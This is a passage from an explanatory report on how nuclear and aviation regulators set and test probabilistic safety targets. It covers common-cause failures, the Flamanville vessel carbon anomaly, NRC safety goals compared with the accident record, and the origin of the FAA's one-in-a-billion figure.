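The combined figure is eleven times the calculated one, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the calculation is wrong. Better components that made the calculated frequency ten times lower would reduce the total only from 1.1 to about 1.0 in a million. Halving the chance of an error in the calculation would nearly halve the total.

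WENRA therefore expects designers to evaluate the uncertainty in their data and methods, and to match the depth of the proof to both the estimated frequency and their confidence in it. Designers often cannot quantify this uncertainty for severe accidents because, as the IAEA acknowledges, the physics of melting fuel is complicated and there are few experiments. The IAEA instead recommends sensitivity analysis, in which engineers change an assumption, repeat the calculation and check whether the conclusion still holds.

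They look in particular for cliff edges, where a small change in one quantity makes the outcome much worse. In the previous section's boron calculation, for example, halving the amount of borated water that mixed with the slug was enough to restart the chain reaction.

Sensitivity analysis can show that an uncertainty does not matter, although it does not produce a probability. If the fuel survives even under the worst plausible mixing, engineers do not need to know how likely good mixing is. But they can only vary the assumptions they have thought of, and no run will include a mechanism that the model leaves out. WENRA therefore wants designers to validate their computer codes against the specific phenomena in question.

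### Opening the valves in time

Probability matters most where the plant depends on ordinary equipment, such as the valves that relieve the pressure before molten fuel escapes from the reactor vessel. A core melt at high pressure starts with a small leak, or with coolant boiling away through a relief valve, because a large break would empty the circuit and lower the pressure by itself.

The IAEA divides the proof into two parts. A deterministic analysis has to show that opening the valves lowers the pressure far enough and soon enough. A probabilistic assessment then has to show that the valves will open, taking into account the chance that operators fail to act. The IAEA considers traditional methods adequate for the second part.

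In the following example the numbers are again illustrative. A plant has two trains, each a complete set of valves, controls and power supply that can lower the pressure alone. Each train fails once in 100 demands. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 demands:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

Now suppose that a tenth of each train's failures have a cause that disables both. Shared causes then defeat the system with a probability of 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Each train also fails for its own reasons with a probability of 0.009, and to a close approximation the total is:

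0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.00108

The system fails about once in 900 demands, eleven times as often as first calculated. Adding more equipment of the same kind does not fix this problem.

| Illustrative arrangement | Calculation | Chance of failure on demand |
|---|---|---|
| Two trains, fully independent | 0.01² | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two trains, a tenth of failures shared | 0.001 + 0.009² | About 1 in 900 |
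| Three identical trains, the same tenth shared by all | 0.001 + 0.009³ | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Two identical trains plus an independent one of a different design | 0.00108 × 0.01 | About 1 in 90,000 |
| Two identical trains, both opened by an operator who fails once in 100 times | 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00108 | About 1 in 90 |

A third identical train barely improves the result here, while a train of a different design improves it a hundredfold. In the last row, the operator matters more than everything else because both trains depend on the same person.

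The hardest number to obtain is the tenth, the fraction of failures that are shared. With these figures, testing both trains twice a year at one plant would reveal one shared failure in 500 years on average. Engineers therefore have to rely on experience from many plants, whose equipment may differ, and on judgement about what the two trains have in common.

This is why the IAEA wants designers to search for shared causes directly, remove them as far as practicable and justify any that remain. Some of these causes are human errors made long before the accident, such as a technician leaving the power disconnected on both trains. Periodic tests, checks after maintenance and regular checks that valves are in the right position can reveal such errors.

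If a core melt at high pressure would otherwise occur once in 100,000 years, independent trains reduce the frequency to once in a billion years. If shared failures are included, it is about once in 90 million years. Both figures look tiny, and a reader who saw only the final number could not tell whether it included shared failures.

### Routes around the containment

Pipes, cables and hatches pass through the walls of a containment, and radioactivity could escape through any of these openings. Some matter only if the core has already melted, but others can also start the accident. For example, a pipe might connect the reactor's high-pressure circuit to a low-pressure cooling system outside the containment, with closed valves in between. If the valves fail, the low-pressure piping is exposed to the full pressure and may burst. The core would then lose coolant through a break outside the containment,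 and radioactivity could escape by the same route.

One remedy is to build the outside pipe strong enough for the full pressure, so that it does not burst if the valves fail. Another is to improve the isolation with redundant valves, leak detection and automatic closing. The IAEA expects the designer to review every penetration of the containment systematically and estimate how often each could become a bypass.

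The estimate draws on several kinds of evidence. Engineers can calculate the reliability of isolation valves with fault trees, diagrams that trace how failures of power supplies, signals and operators combine. Fault trees are less useful for assessing the strength of a pipe or the condition of thousands of steam generator tubes, so for those the designer has to use other probabilistic methods, deterministic analysis, inspection results and engineering judgement.

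Small chances of a release add up. If a containment had 100 penetrations, each with a one-in-100-million chance per year of causing a release, the total chance would be one in a million per year. An analysis of only one penetration would leave out 99 per cent of that total.

The IAEA treats the usual layers of protection against fuel melting as the minimum when the crew cannot close a release route in time, such as an open equipment hatch during refuelling. It expects the designer to strengthen those layers where necessary.

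### A vessel that must not break

If the steel vessel around the core broke suddenly, nothing could hold cooling water around the fuel. A pressure wave or flying fragments could also damage the containment. The plant's safety systems are not designed for this, so the plant would go directly from level 1 of defence in depth to a severe accident. WENRA reserves its strictest standard of proof for events of this kind.

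For some other large components, such as the steam generator shells, the IAEA lets the designer show either that they are extremely unlikely to fail or that the containment would survive if they did. The designer has to rely entirely on prevention for the reactor vessel.

A fast fracture requires three conditions at the same time, according to IRSN's *Note on the assessment of the serviceability of the closure head* (2017). The steel must contain a flaw of a harmful size, position and orientation. Its toughness, or resistance to the spread of a crack, must be too low. It must also be under a large load, from pressure or a sudden change in temperature.

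The safety case addresses all three. The manufacturer has to choose a suitable steel, make the vessel as free of defects as possible, and ensure that it can tolerate any that remain. Engineers need to know how defects grow. Operators have to limit corrosion, repeated heating and cooling, and sudden cooling under pressure, and monitor continuously for leaks. Inspectors check for new flaws throughout the vessel's life.

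Probability plays a small role. The IAEA says the assessment should not be limited to fault trees or to failure rates from past catastrophic failures. It suggests adding probabilistic fracture mechanics, which estimates the chance of a break from properties such as the toughness of the steel and the stresses left in the welds. Those inputs depend on measurements, deterministic analysis and engineering judgement. The argument is therefore no more reliable than the manufacture and inspection behind it, and at Flamanville 3 the manufacture turned out to be defective.

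### The carbon in the Flamanville vessel

French rules from 2005 required manufacturers to test ordinary zones of nuclear pressure equipment as well as the most highly stressed ones. Areva's Creusot Forge plant started making the closure head, the removable top dome of the Flamanville EPR's reactor vessel, in 2006, according to Révolution Énergétique's *L’EPR de Flamanville entre officiellement en phase d’exploitation*. The regulator ASN reminded Areva of the testing requirement in July 2007, according to ASN's *Background to the discovery of the anomaly affecting the Flamanville EPR*. In late 2014, tests on a replica revealed too much carbon in the steel of the closure head and the vessel's bottom dome. ASN made the finding public on 7 April 2015.

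The specification allowed at most 0.22 per cent carbon, but the tests found up to 0.32 per cent in places. A large steel ingot cools unevenly, and carbon collects in certain zones that the forge is supposed to cut away. The EPR's domes needed a heavier ingot than earlier vessels did, and Creusot Forge did not remove enough of the carbon-rich metal. The excess carbon made the steel less tough and raised the temperature at which it changes from brittle to ductile by a few tens of degrees.

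Areva could not cut samples out of the real domes without ruining them, so it tested three full-size domes made by the same process and originally intended for EPRs in the United States and Britain. ASN appointed outside organisations to monitor the programme and made sure that laboratories independent of Areva did most of the work.

ASN's *Flamanville 3 EPR reactor pressure vessel anomaly* (2017) describes the argument that followed. Inspections of the real domes had found no flaws large enough to detect, so Areva assumed that each contained the smallest flaw the inspectors could have found. It then calculated the stresses that sudden temperature changes and other loads would put on that flaw, in accidents as well as in normal operation, and worked out a reserve factor:

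reserve factor = toughness / (safety factor × stress)

A reserve factor above 1 meets the criterion. In made-up units, a toughness of 150, a safety factor of 2 and a stress of 50 give a reserve factor of 1.5. If carbon reduces the toughness to 120, the factor falls to 1.2. The dome still passes, but it has lost more than half of its margin. At Flamanville, the carbon reduced the factors significantly, but they all stayed above 1.

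At the end of 2016, Areva concluded that both domes were fit for service and needed no extra inspections during operation. IRSN and ASN's pressure equipment department accepted that the steel was strong enough, but wanted regular inspections for flaws that might appear later. They wrote that a manufacturing process that could not exclude excess carbon had weakened the first level of defence in depth, and that a calculation of margins could not by itself restore the guarantees this level is meant to provide. This point is crucial because the first level is the only defence against vessel rupture.

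ASN took the same position in June 2017. It required additional inspections of the vessel, which were feasible for the lower head. The closure head was harder to inspect because many openings for control rods and instruments pass through it, and nobody was certain that inspectors could check it properly. ASN therefore allowed EDF, the operator, to use the closure head only until the end of 2024, because a replacement would take about seven years to make.

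The reactor itself then ran late. In 2023 ASN agreed that EDF could start it with the old head and replace the head during the first complete inspection outage, according to Révolution Énergétique's *Réacteur nucléaire EPR de Flamanville*. EDF loaded the fuel in May 2024. ASNR, the new body into which ASN had merged, authorised the replacement on 22 April 2026 in *Décision n° CODEP-DCN-2026-025339*.

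EDF planned to stop the reactor on 26 September 2026 for about 350 days and change the head during the outage, according to Boursorama's agency report *Nucléaire : l'EPR de Flamanville à l'arrêt samedi pour sa première inspection approfondie*. The programme also includes an inspection of the vessel. Staff were still shutting the reactor down on 1 October, according to a regulator's notice quoted in Vos Actualités' *350 jours d'arrêt et déjà un incident* (2026), so the old head was still in place then. Révolution Énergétique reported before the outage that EDF had asked to postpone some checks on pressure equipment, but not the vessel inspection.

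The extension probably affected safety less than the dates suggest, even though it looks like a regulator giving way to a schedule. A head ages mainly in use, and this one had been on a working reactor for only about two years when the outage began. IRSN had recommended in 2017 that EDF replace it "within a few years" if inspection proved impossible. The lower head is expected to stay in service longer. EDF and Areva designed the plant to run for 60 years, and ASN's 2017 position called for inspections of the lower head but set no date for replacing it.

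After the excess carbon was discovered in one vessel, ASN and EDF looked for it elsewhere. EDF reported that steam generators at 18 of its 58 reactors might contain steel with a similar excess, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The claim that large components will not break depends on manufacturing quality, so a mistake in a forging process can weaken that claim at many plants at once.

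### Judgement presented as certainty

A sceptic could object that this route presents judgement as certainty. Someone has to judge how large a flaw inspectors might miss, what share of valve failures have a common cause, and whether a crew will act in time. Once the regulator agrees, the accident counts as "practically eliminated". The official wording can also be stronger than the evidence. In its 2017 notice, ASN wrote that the safety case must demonstrate that it is "impossible for the vessel to fracture", but Areva's evidence was a set of reserve factors above 1.

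Regulators reply that they have never hidden the role of judgement, and IRSN's account of how French and German experts chose the word "practically" supports them. The experts' guidelines of 2000 call practical elimination "a matter of judgement". The regulators also refuse to accept a general probability limit as proof, which keeps a single number from replacing the argument. WENRA adds that the provisions supporting a claim must remain in place and valid throughout the plant's life, which gives inspectors a reason to keep checking.

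The Flamanville case supports much of this reply. When new evidence reduced confidence in the vessel, the regulator responded with inspections and a limit on how long the closure head could be used, even though the calculated margins still met the criteria. The reasoning was also open to challenge, since IRSN and ASN discussed the anomaly with local information commissions at three meetings before the 2017 assessment.

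But the reply does not settle how much confidence is enough. Neither the IAEA's guide nor WENRA's position gives a scale for "high", so two competent regulators could examine the same evidence and reach different decisions. A regulator is also in a different position once the vessel exists, because rejecting it then costs far more than rejecting a drawing. A designer can respond to doubt about the valves or a bypass route by adding a different kind of equipment, but there is no second barrier to add for the vessel. If the judgement about the steel is wrong, the remaining protection is the off-site emergency plan.

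## Numerical targets for core damage and large releases

Vessels, valves and bypass routes each need their own engineering case, but regulators also want a figure for the plant as a whole. They usually set one target for core damage, an accident that severely damages the fuel, and another for a large release of radioactivity. The estimated number of core damage accidents per reactor-year is called the core damage frequency. The target for large releases is lower because a large release usually requires both core damage and a containment that fails or is bypassed.

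### How the United States arrived at its numbers

Until 1975 nobody had a method for calculating the overall risk from a water-cooled reactor, according to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in August 2025. In 1976 the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards suggested a limit of one in a million per reactor-year for a serious accident, meaning one about as harmful as the crash of a mid-sized airliner. After Three Mile Island, a presidential commission and the NRC's own inquiry both urged the NRC to specify how safe a reactor had to be.

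The committee's 1980 trial proposal used pairs of numbers, with an upper number above which a risk would be unacceptable and a lower number as the goal. Whether a plant needed improvements beyond that would depend on their cost, with a tentative ceiling of 1 million dollars for each cancer death averted and 5 million for each early death averted.

The NRC's final policy statement, issued in August 1986, has single numbers instead. It begins with two goals in words. A nuclear plant should add no significant risk to the life and health of any individual, and the risk to society should be no greater than that of competing ways to generate electricity. Two numerical objectives measure whether plants meet these goals:

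- For an average person living within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
- For people living within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

An industry guide that the NRC endorsed in 2020 puts these at five in 10 million and two in a million per plant-year. Both figures are based on the assumption that each year about one American in 2,000 dies in an accident and one in 500 dies of cancer.

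The number of deaths depends on how many people live nearby and how fast they leave, so the NRC looked for simpler measures that depend mainly on the plant. It had included a core-melt frequency of one in 10,000 per year in a trial version of the policy in 1983 and left it out in 1986. In 1990 the commissioners brought it back as "a very useful subsidiary benchmark".

A target for large releases was harder to set. The 1986 statement proposed a frequency below one in a million per year but did not define "large". NRC staff tried to define it and reported in 1993 that any definition combined with that frequency would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives. The commissioners let them stop work on the definition. A few years later, the staff settled on "large early release", meaning a significant release that escapes before people nearby have evacuated and could cause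 prompt health effects. They set the benchmark at one in 100,000 per year, which they estimated a plant would need to meet the prompt-death objective.

None of these figures is a legal limit. The NRC's head of operations, Travers (2001), told the commissioners in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* that the policy statement "was not a regulation". The commissioners had decided in 1990 that the calculations were too uncertain to serve as licensing standards.

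The benchmarks still affect decisions. When an operator wants to change a plant whose estimated frequencies exceed them, the NRC expects the change to lower the risk or leave it the same. Before requiring an improvement beyond the legal minimum of "adequate protection", the NRC checks whether it would increase safety substantially. A cut in core damage frequency of one in 10,000 or more clearly qualifies, but the benefit must still justify the cost.

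The health objectives leave out contaminated land and lost homes. NRC staff noted in 1997 that Chernobyl had shown how much these can matter to a society. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, the staff gave the commissioners the option of creating a policy on property damage, but the commissioners chose only to update the guidance on cost-benefit analysis. Practical elimination is broader in this respect, because a release can count as large even if nobody dies. The Fukushima accident kept people out of their homes for years but caused no known early deaths from radiation, so it would hardly count against the first American objective.

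### Targets elsewhere

European regulators looked for common figures but did not agree on any. In WENRA's *Safety Objectives for New Power Reactors* (2009), their working group reported that some member countries used a core damage target below one in 100,000 per year for new reactors. This matched the advice of INSAG, the IAEA's advisory group, which recommended one in 10,000 for existing plants and a figure at least ten times lower for new ones. Opponents of a common target pointed out that some countries believed certain existing reactors had already reached one in 100,000, and that countries may calculate the frequency differently. The group still thought national targets were useful for pressing applicants to make real safety improvements, but not as a pass mark.

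| Set by | Target | What it counts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC, 1986 | About 1 in 2 million per plant-year | Prompt death of an average person within a mile | Policy, not binding |
| NRC, 1986 | About 1 in 500,000 per plant-year | Fatal cancer among people within 10 miles | Policy, not binding |
| NRC, 1986 | 1 in 1,000,000 per reactor-year | Large release, undefined | Guideline, now only for new plants before they first load fuel |
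| NRC, 1990 | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | Core damage | Benchmark, not binding |
| NRC, 1990 | 1 in 10 core-damage accidents | Containment failure | Objective for new designs, not binding |
| NRC, 1997 | 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year | Large early release | Benchmark, not binding |
| INSAG, 1999 | 1 in 10,000 per year for existing plants, at least ten times lower for new ones | Core damage from all causes, in all operating states | Advice |
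| Some WENRA countries | Below 1 in 100,000 per year | Core damage in new reactors | National targets |
| Dutch draft guideline, 2025 | Below 1 in 1,000,000 per year | Accidents that an applicant calls "extremely unlikely" | Draft |

### From equipment failures to a frequency

A probabilistic safety assessment starts with a list of initiating events, such as a burst pipe, a power cut or an earthquake, and an estimated frequency for each. For each event, analysts draw an event tree, which branches wherever a safety system or an operator could stop the accident. Each branch has a probability, often calculated with a fault tree. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence, and analysts find its frequency by multiplying the initiating event's frequency by the probabilities of the branches along the path.

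Here is one path, with made-up numbers. A plant loses power from the grid once in 20 years. Its backup generators all fail in one case out of 500, and in one case out of ten the crew cannot restore power before the fuel overheats:

1/20 × 1/500 × 1/10 = 1/100,000 per year

The first set of event trees gives the frequency of each sequence that ends in core damage. A second set traces what then happens to the melted fuel and the containment. Analysts sort the outcomes into release categories by how much radioactivity escapes, when, and by what route. They add up the frequencies of the sequences in each category to get the category's frequency. To compare a plant with the American health objectives, they need a third stage, which uses data on the weather and the local population to estimate radiation doses and deaths.

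The next table extends the example to a whole plant, though a real assessment has far more sequences.

| Initiating event (illustrative) | Frequency per year | Chance of core damage | Core damage per million years | Chance that core damage leads to a large release | Large releases per million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of grid power | 1 in 20 | 1 in 5,000 | 10 | 1 in 20 | 0.5 |
| Small pipe break inside the containment | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 1 in 20 | 0.1 |
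| Severe earthquake | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20 | 5 | 1 in 5 | 1.0 |
| Pipe break outside the containment | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 2 | 0.5 | Certain | 0.5 |
| Total | | | 17.5 | | 2.1 |

The plant's core damage frequency is one in 57,000 per year, which meets the American benchmark but not the target of one in 100,000 for new reactors. No single sequence exceeds one large release per million years, but together they total 2.1. This is why the IAEA's guide recommends checking the combined frequency of all sequences against any target. The pipe break outside the containment causes 3 per cent of the core damage but 24 per cent of the large releases, so a plant with a low core damage frequency can still have a high frequency of large releases.

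Every input is uncertain, and the NRC uses the mean of the range of estimates. When the estimates differ widely, the most pessimistic ones account for most of the mean, as in the previous section's example of a calculation that might be wrong. But the mean reflects only the uncertainties that analysts included in the model. The NRC's advisory committee warned in 1987 of "inevitable incompleteness in analysis" and said that regulators had to leave enough margin for it.

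The results can also depend heavily on who does the calculation. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an American advocacy group, compared the Sequoyah and Watts Bar plants in Tennessee, which share a design and an owner. An accident at Watts Bar was about 13 times as likely as one at Sequoyah in the first calculations, but only twice as likely in later ones. Two plants of the same design can differ for good reasons, such as their sites or backup systems. But the drop from 13 to two after recalculation is larger than many of the differences between a plant that meets a target and one that misses it.

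### Five damaged cores in 20,000 reactor-years

The world's nuclear power plants have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. In that time five large power reactors have suffered severe core damage: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. A wider definition would add partial melts in several early reactors.

5 / 20,000 = 1 in 4,000 per reactor-year

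If the true rate were one in 10,000, the expected number of events would be two. The chance of five or more independent events would then be about 5 per cent, so that many would be strong but not conclusive evidence that the fleet had missed the benchmark.

The Fukushima meltdowns were not independent, however, because the same earthquake and tsunami disabled all three reactors. Counting accidents instead of cores gives a different result:

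3 / 20,000 = about 1 in 6,700 per reactor-year

With two accidents expected, the chance of three or more is 32 per cent, so the same history now looks unremarkable. The target counts damaged cores, but the statistical test needs independent events, and a tsunami that hits several reactors at once can damage several cores in a single event. Assessing each reactor alone also misses this problem. The IAEA now wants designers to consider an external hazard that strikes all the units on a site together when they work out how much portable emergency equipment the site needs.

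Three accidents are too few to estimate the rate precisely. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from one in 32,000 to one in 2,300 per reactor-year, and one more accident would raise the central estimate by a third.

The record says more about large releases. The containment at Three Mile Island held nearly all of the radioactivity, which leaves two accidents with large releases, Chernobyl and Fukushima Daiichi:

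2 / 20,000 = 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year

At one in a million, the expected number of such accidents would be 0.02, and the chance of two or more would be about one in 5,000. The world's reactors taken together almost certainly did not meet the one-in-a-million figure.

American plants did better, but they provide less data. In roughly 4,500 reactor-years they have had one severe core-damage accident and no large release. At the benchmark rate of one in 10,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one core-damage accident in that time would be 36 per cent, so the American record is compatible with the benchmark, but also with a rate several times higher.

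### Whether the record refutes the calculations

The accident record gives critics of probabilistic assessment a good argument. Suppose the calculated core damage frequency had averaged one in 50,000 per reactor-year across the world's plants. The expected number of accidents would then be 0.4, and the chance of three or more would be below 1 per cent, so either the world was very unlucky or the calculations left something out.

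Fukushima Daiichi shows how that can happen. Suppose the analysts of the illustrative plant above had overlooked a flood that overtops the sea wall once in 2,000 years and destroys the core one time in five. This flood adds 100 core-damage accidents per million years to the 17.5 they had counted, so the plant misses the American benchmark it had seemed to meet comfortably. Improving its pumps and valves would have made little difference.

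Defenders of the calculations answer that the accident record combines very different reactors. Chernobyl's reactor gained power when its coolant boiled, while most water-cooled reactors lose power, so its accident is weak evidence about them. At Fukushima Daiichi, the main error was in the estimate of the tsunami hazard at that site. Such an estimate can be wrong even if the figures for the equipment are right, and the error does not apply to a plant far from the sea. Operators and regulators also changed plants after each accident. After Fukushima, the IAEA added requirements that designs let crews connect portable equipment to restore power, cool the containment and refill the fuel pool.

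Each reply is reasonable for its own accident, but together they leave almost no accidents to count, and a sceptic can expect the next plant that fails to have some peculiarity too. The IAEA has conceded part of the point about natural hazards. It acknowledges that extreme earthquakes and tsunamis have exceeded the levels plants were designed for, and that engineers cannot always estimate confidently enough how often a hazard will reach a given level. When they can't, it recommends that designers add a margin above the design level instead of trying to estimate a frequency.

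The claim about upgrades is the hardest to check. About 400 reactors have run for the 15 years since Fukushima, or 6,000 reactor-years, without a severe core-damage accident. If the upgrades had achieved nothing and the rate were still one in 4,000 reactor-years, the chance of such a record would be 22 per cent. If the rate had fallen to one in 100,000, the chance would be 94 per cent. The record is therefore some evidence that the upgrades worked, but it is only about four times as likely at the lower rate as at the higher one. The same 400 reactors would need to run for about 750 years without a core melt before experience alone could establish a rate as low as one in 100,000 with 95 per cent confidence.

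So the critics are right about large releases from the past fleet, where the gap between one in a million and the record is too big for chance to explain. The record cannot show whether a new reactor meets its target. Confidence that it does has to come from the model and the engineering behind it, and Fukushima is a reason to be most distrustful of the parts that deal with rare natural hazards.

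### What American reforms have changed

When the NRC published its history in August 2025, the safety goal policy statement was the same as in 1986. In 2001, the commissioners had turned down a revision that would have added the core damage and large early release benchmarks. Since then, the rules around the statement have started to change quickly.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on 23 May 2025. It directed the NRC to revise its regulations and guidance wholesale and to issue the final versions within 18 months, by 23 November 2026. The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* listed 28 rulemakings as of March 2026. None of their titles mentions the safety goals, but one rulemaking would rescind functions of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which drafted the first trial goals.

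On 30 March 2026 the NRC published Part 53, a new licensing framework for commercial reactors. It limits the radiation dose at the site boundary to 25 rem over two hours for the accidents that a plant's safety systems must handle (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors*, 2026). American siting rules already used a 25-rem limit in the 1970s.

Part 53 makes a larger change for rarer and more complicated accidents. Applicants propose their own measures of overall risk and their own objectives for them, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* (2026). The NRC reviews these proposals. Probabilistic assessment becomes central to decisions such as which equipment counts as safety-related, whereas under the older rules it mostly supplemented them. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* reports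 that the NRC also changed an earlier proposal on health objectives before it completed the rule.

Zhang (2026) reports in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* that a separate proposal would remove the requirement to keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable". That requirement is part of radiation protection and does not set accident frequencies. But like the duty to make reasonably practicable improvements, it is meant to keep operators reducing a risk after they have met the limit.

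The proposal most relevant to frequency targets came out on 16 July 2026 and covers reactor licensing, safety oversight and siting. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said it "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". According to Power Magazine, the NRC would still base its formal safety findings on "reasonable assurance", its existing standard. Public meeting slides from the NRC (2026) include an item on "determinate and data backed thresholds" for reactor safety assessments. The comment period ended on 31 August. If the final rule contains a frequency threshold, it would be legally binding, unlike the 1986 goals.

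## Where the one-in-a-billion figure comes from and what it means

American nuclear regulators set their goals by comparing a reactor's risk with other risks that people already face. Aviation regulators instead set a limit for new aircraft by starting from the accident rate of existing ones in the 1960s and dividing it twice, as the FAA explains in an appendix to its 2024 guidance.

### Two divisions

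British regulators did the first part of the calculation for Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner. In the Concorde Transport Supersonique Standard, they took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours. They estimated that roughly a tenth of these came from hazards in the design of aircraft systems, such as flight controls and electrical power. Systems in a new aircraft should therefore cause a severe accident less than once in 10 million flight hours.

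The standard applied this ceiling to all catastrophic failure conditions together and gave no figure for individual ones, because the regulators did not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however improbable. The ceiling was hard to use because nobody could tell whether an aircraft met it until engineers had analysed every system numerically and added up the results.

When the regulators carried the Concorde rules over into the British Civil Airworthiness Requirements, they assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

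1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour

*AMJ25.1309 Change15*, guidance from the European authorities of the time, acknowledges that the figure of 100 was assumed "arbitrarily".

The starting accident rate was also rough. In *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments*, Vincent (2021) gives a rate of about four accidents per million hours from all causes in the 1970s. A tenth of that is four per 10 million hours, so on his account the ceiling of one per 10 million required a fourfold improvement. On the FAA's account, the ceiling only kept new aircraft from being worse than existing ones. The Flight Safety Foundation, citing Boeing data, reports that jets had more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959 and fewer than five in 1969. If flights averaged two hours, five per million departures would be 2.5 per million hours, so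 the British figure was probably right only to within a factor of a few.

The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982. Aircraft were gaining more systems whose failure could destroy them, and the FAA wanted to keep catastrophic accidents from becoming more likely as a result.

### The scale from minor to catastrophic

The British requirements had four severity categories. The FAA used three at first and made "hazardous" a separate category only in *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule that brought its standards closer to Europe's.

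The last two columns of the table apply the limits to an illustrative fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 25 years. That is 75,000 hours per aircraft and 75 million for the fleet.

| Severity | Effect | Permitted likelihood | Limit per flight hour | Expected events per aircraft at the limit | Expected events in the fleet at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | Any | None | – | – |
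| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 1 in 1,000 | 75 | 75,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | Remote | 1 in 100,000 | 0.75 | 750 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million | 0.0075 | 7.5 |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 1 in a billion | 0.000075 | 0.075 |

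The FAA also defines each likelihood in words, and the definitions broadly fit these results. A "probable" condition will occur at least once in the life of each aircraft, while an "extremely remote" one may occur a few times in the life of the whole fleet. The FAA does not ask for a calculation for minor conditions, because it assumes ordinary industry practice is good enough.

### What "not anticipated to occur" covers

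One catastrophic condition at the limit has about a 7 per cent chance of causing an accident during the life of this fleet, so an engineer can fairly say that they do not anticipate it. With a hundred such conditions, the expected number of accidents is 7.5, and the chance of at least one is above 99.9 per cent. The manufacturer would therefore expect several of its aircraft to crash, even though it could truthfully say that it does not anticipate any particular condition.

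The FAA says it wants catastrophic conditions to be so unlikely that nobody anticipates one on any airliner covered by the standard, but it can only assess one aircraft type at a time. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) reports that the world's commercial jets flew 78.3 million hours in 2025, slightly more than the illustrative fleet flies in 25 years. If all those jets shared one catastrophic condition at the limit, it would cause an accident about once every 13 years.

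### How applicants calculate the average

Manufacturers normally calculate the probability of a failure condition on a flight of average length and divide it by the flight's length in hours. If a failure can stay hidden, they have to average over many flights, because the chance that a backup has already failed grows until the next inspection.

Suppose that flights last three hours and the main component fails three times per million hours, or nine times per million flights. Mechanics check its backup every 600 hours. The backup fails once per million hours, and nobody notices until the next check. The chance that it has failed rises from almost zero just after a check to about 0.0006 just before the next one, so it averages about 0.0003.

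1. Probability per flight: 0.000009 × 0.0003 = 2.7 per billion
2. Probability per flight hour: 2.7 / 3 = 0.9 per billion

The design meets the limit on average, but on the last flight before each check the figure is 1.8 per billion. Regulators have separate rules to restrict hidden failures of this kind.

The inputs are averages too. The FAA has applicants use the steady failure rate of a mature component, which leaves out early faults in new parts and the rise in failures as parts wear out. Applicants deal with wear separately, for example by setting replacement times.

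The limit is also approximate. The FAA's wording is "on the order of" one in a billion, and it may accept a result up to three times higher, or more in individual cases, because it says data on component failures are rarely precise. At three per billion, a single condition would have a 20 per cent chance of causing an accident in the illustrative fleet, and a hundred such conditions would cause 22.5 accidents on average. But the FAA also tells applicants to allow for uncertainty conservatively, and if they have, the true probability may well be lower than the calculated one.

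### The FAA's own limits on the number

The FAA says that its probability values "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations". The values apply only to what it calls "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard. The FAA does not define this phrase, but it most naturally means equipment that fails at a rate engineers can estimate.

Many causes of accidents fall outside that description. The FAA considers it unfeasible to assign probabilities to pilot errors, so it asks whether a crew could reasonably be expected to notice a problem and respond in time. For mistakes in software or in a system's specification, it relies on development assurance, a disciplined process of writing, checking and testing requirements. Section 25.1309 also excludes airframe strength and engine rotor bursts, which other rules cover, and the FAA's analysis does not cover sabotage.

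Experience in service can override a calculated probability. Suppose a manufacturer calculates that a failure condition has a probability of one in a billion per hour, and it then happens within the first million hours of service. If the calculation were right, the chance of that would have been only one in 1,000, so an error in the calculation is the more likely explanation. Under the FAA's guidance, meeting the numerical limit is not enough if relevant experience indicates that the condition can occur.

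The number could also justify weak protection against rare events. The FAA lets applicants assume that a fire breaks out in a cargo compartment 3.5 times in 100 million flight hours. If an uncontrolled fire would destroy the aircraft, an extinguishing system that failed one time in 35 would still satisfy the limit:

3.5/100,000,000 × 1/35 = 1/1,000,000,000 per hour

The FAA therefore also requires that, if such a system has no backup, any single failure that disables it meet the criteria for a major failure condition.

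### How often airliners crash now

IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million. Most killed nobody, and the most common kinds included tail strikes and landing gear problems. From 2021 to 2025 there was one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights, compared with one for every 3.5 million from 2012 to 2016.

Counts of fatal accidents depend on which aircraft and events they include. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, counted half as many as IATA in 2025, according to Human Progress' *Global airline safety improved as accident rates fell in 2025*.

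| Count for 2025 | Fatal accidents | Per million flights |
|---|---|---|
| IATA, jets and turboprops | 8 | 0.21 |
| ICAO | 4 | 0.11 |
| Boeing, larger jets only | 3 | 0.09 |

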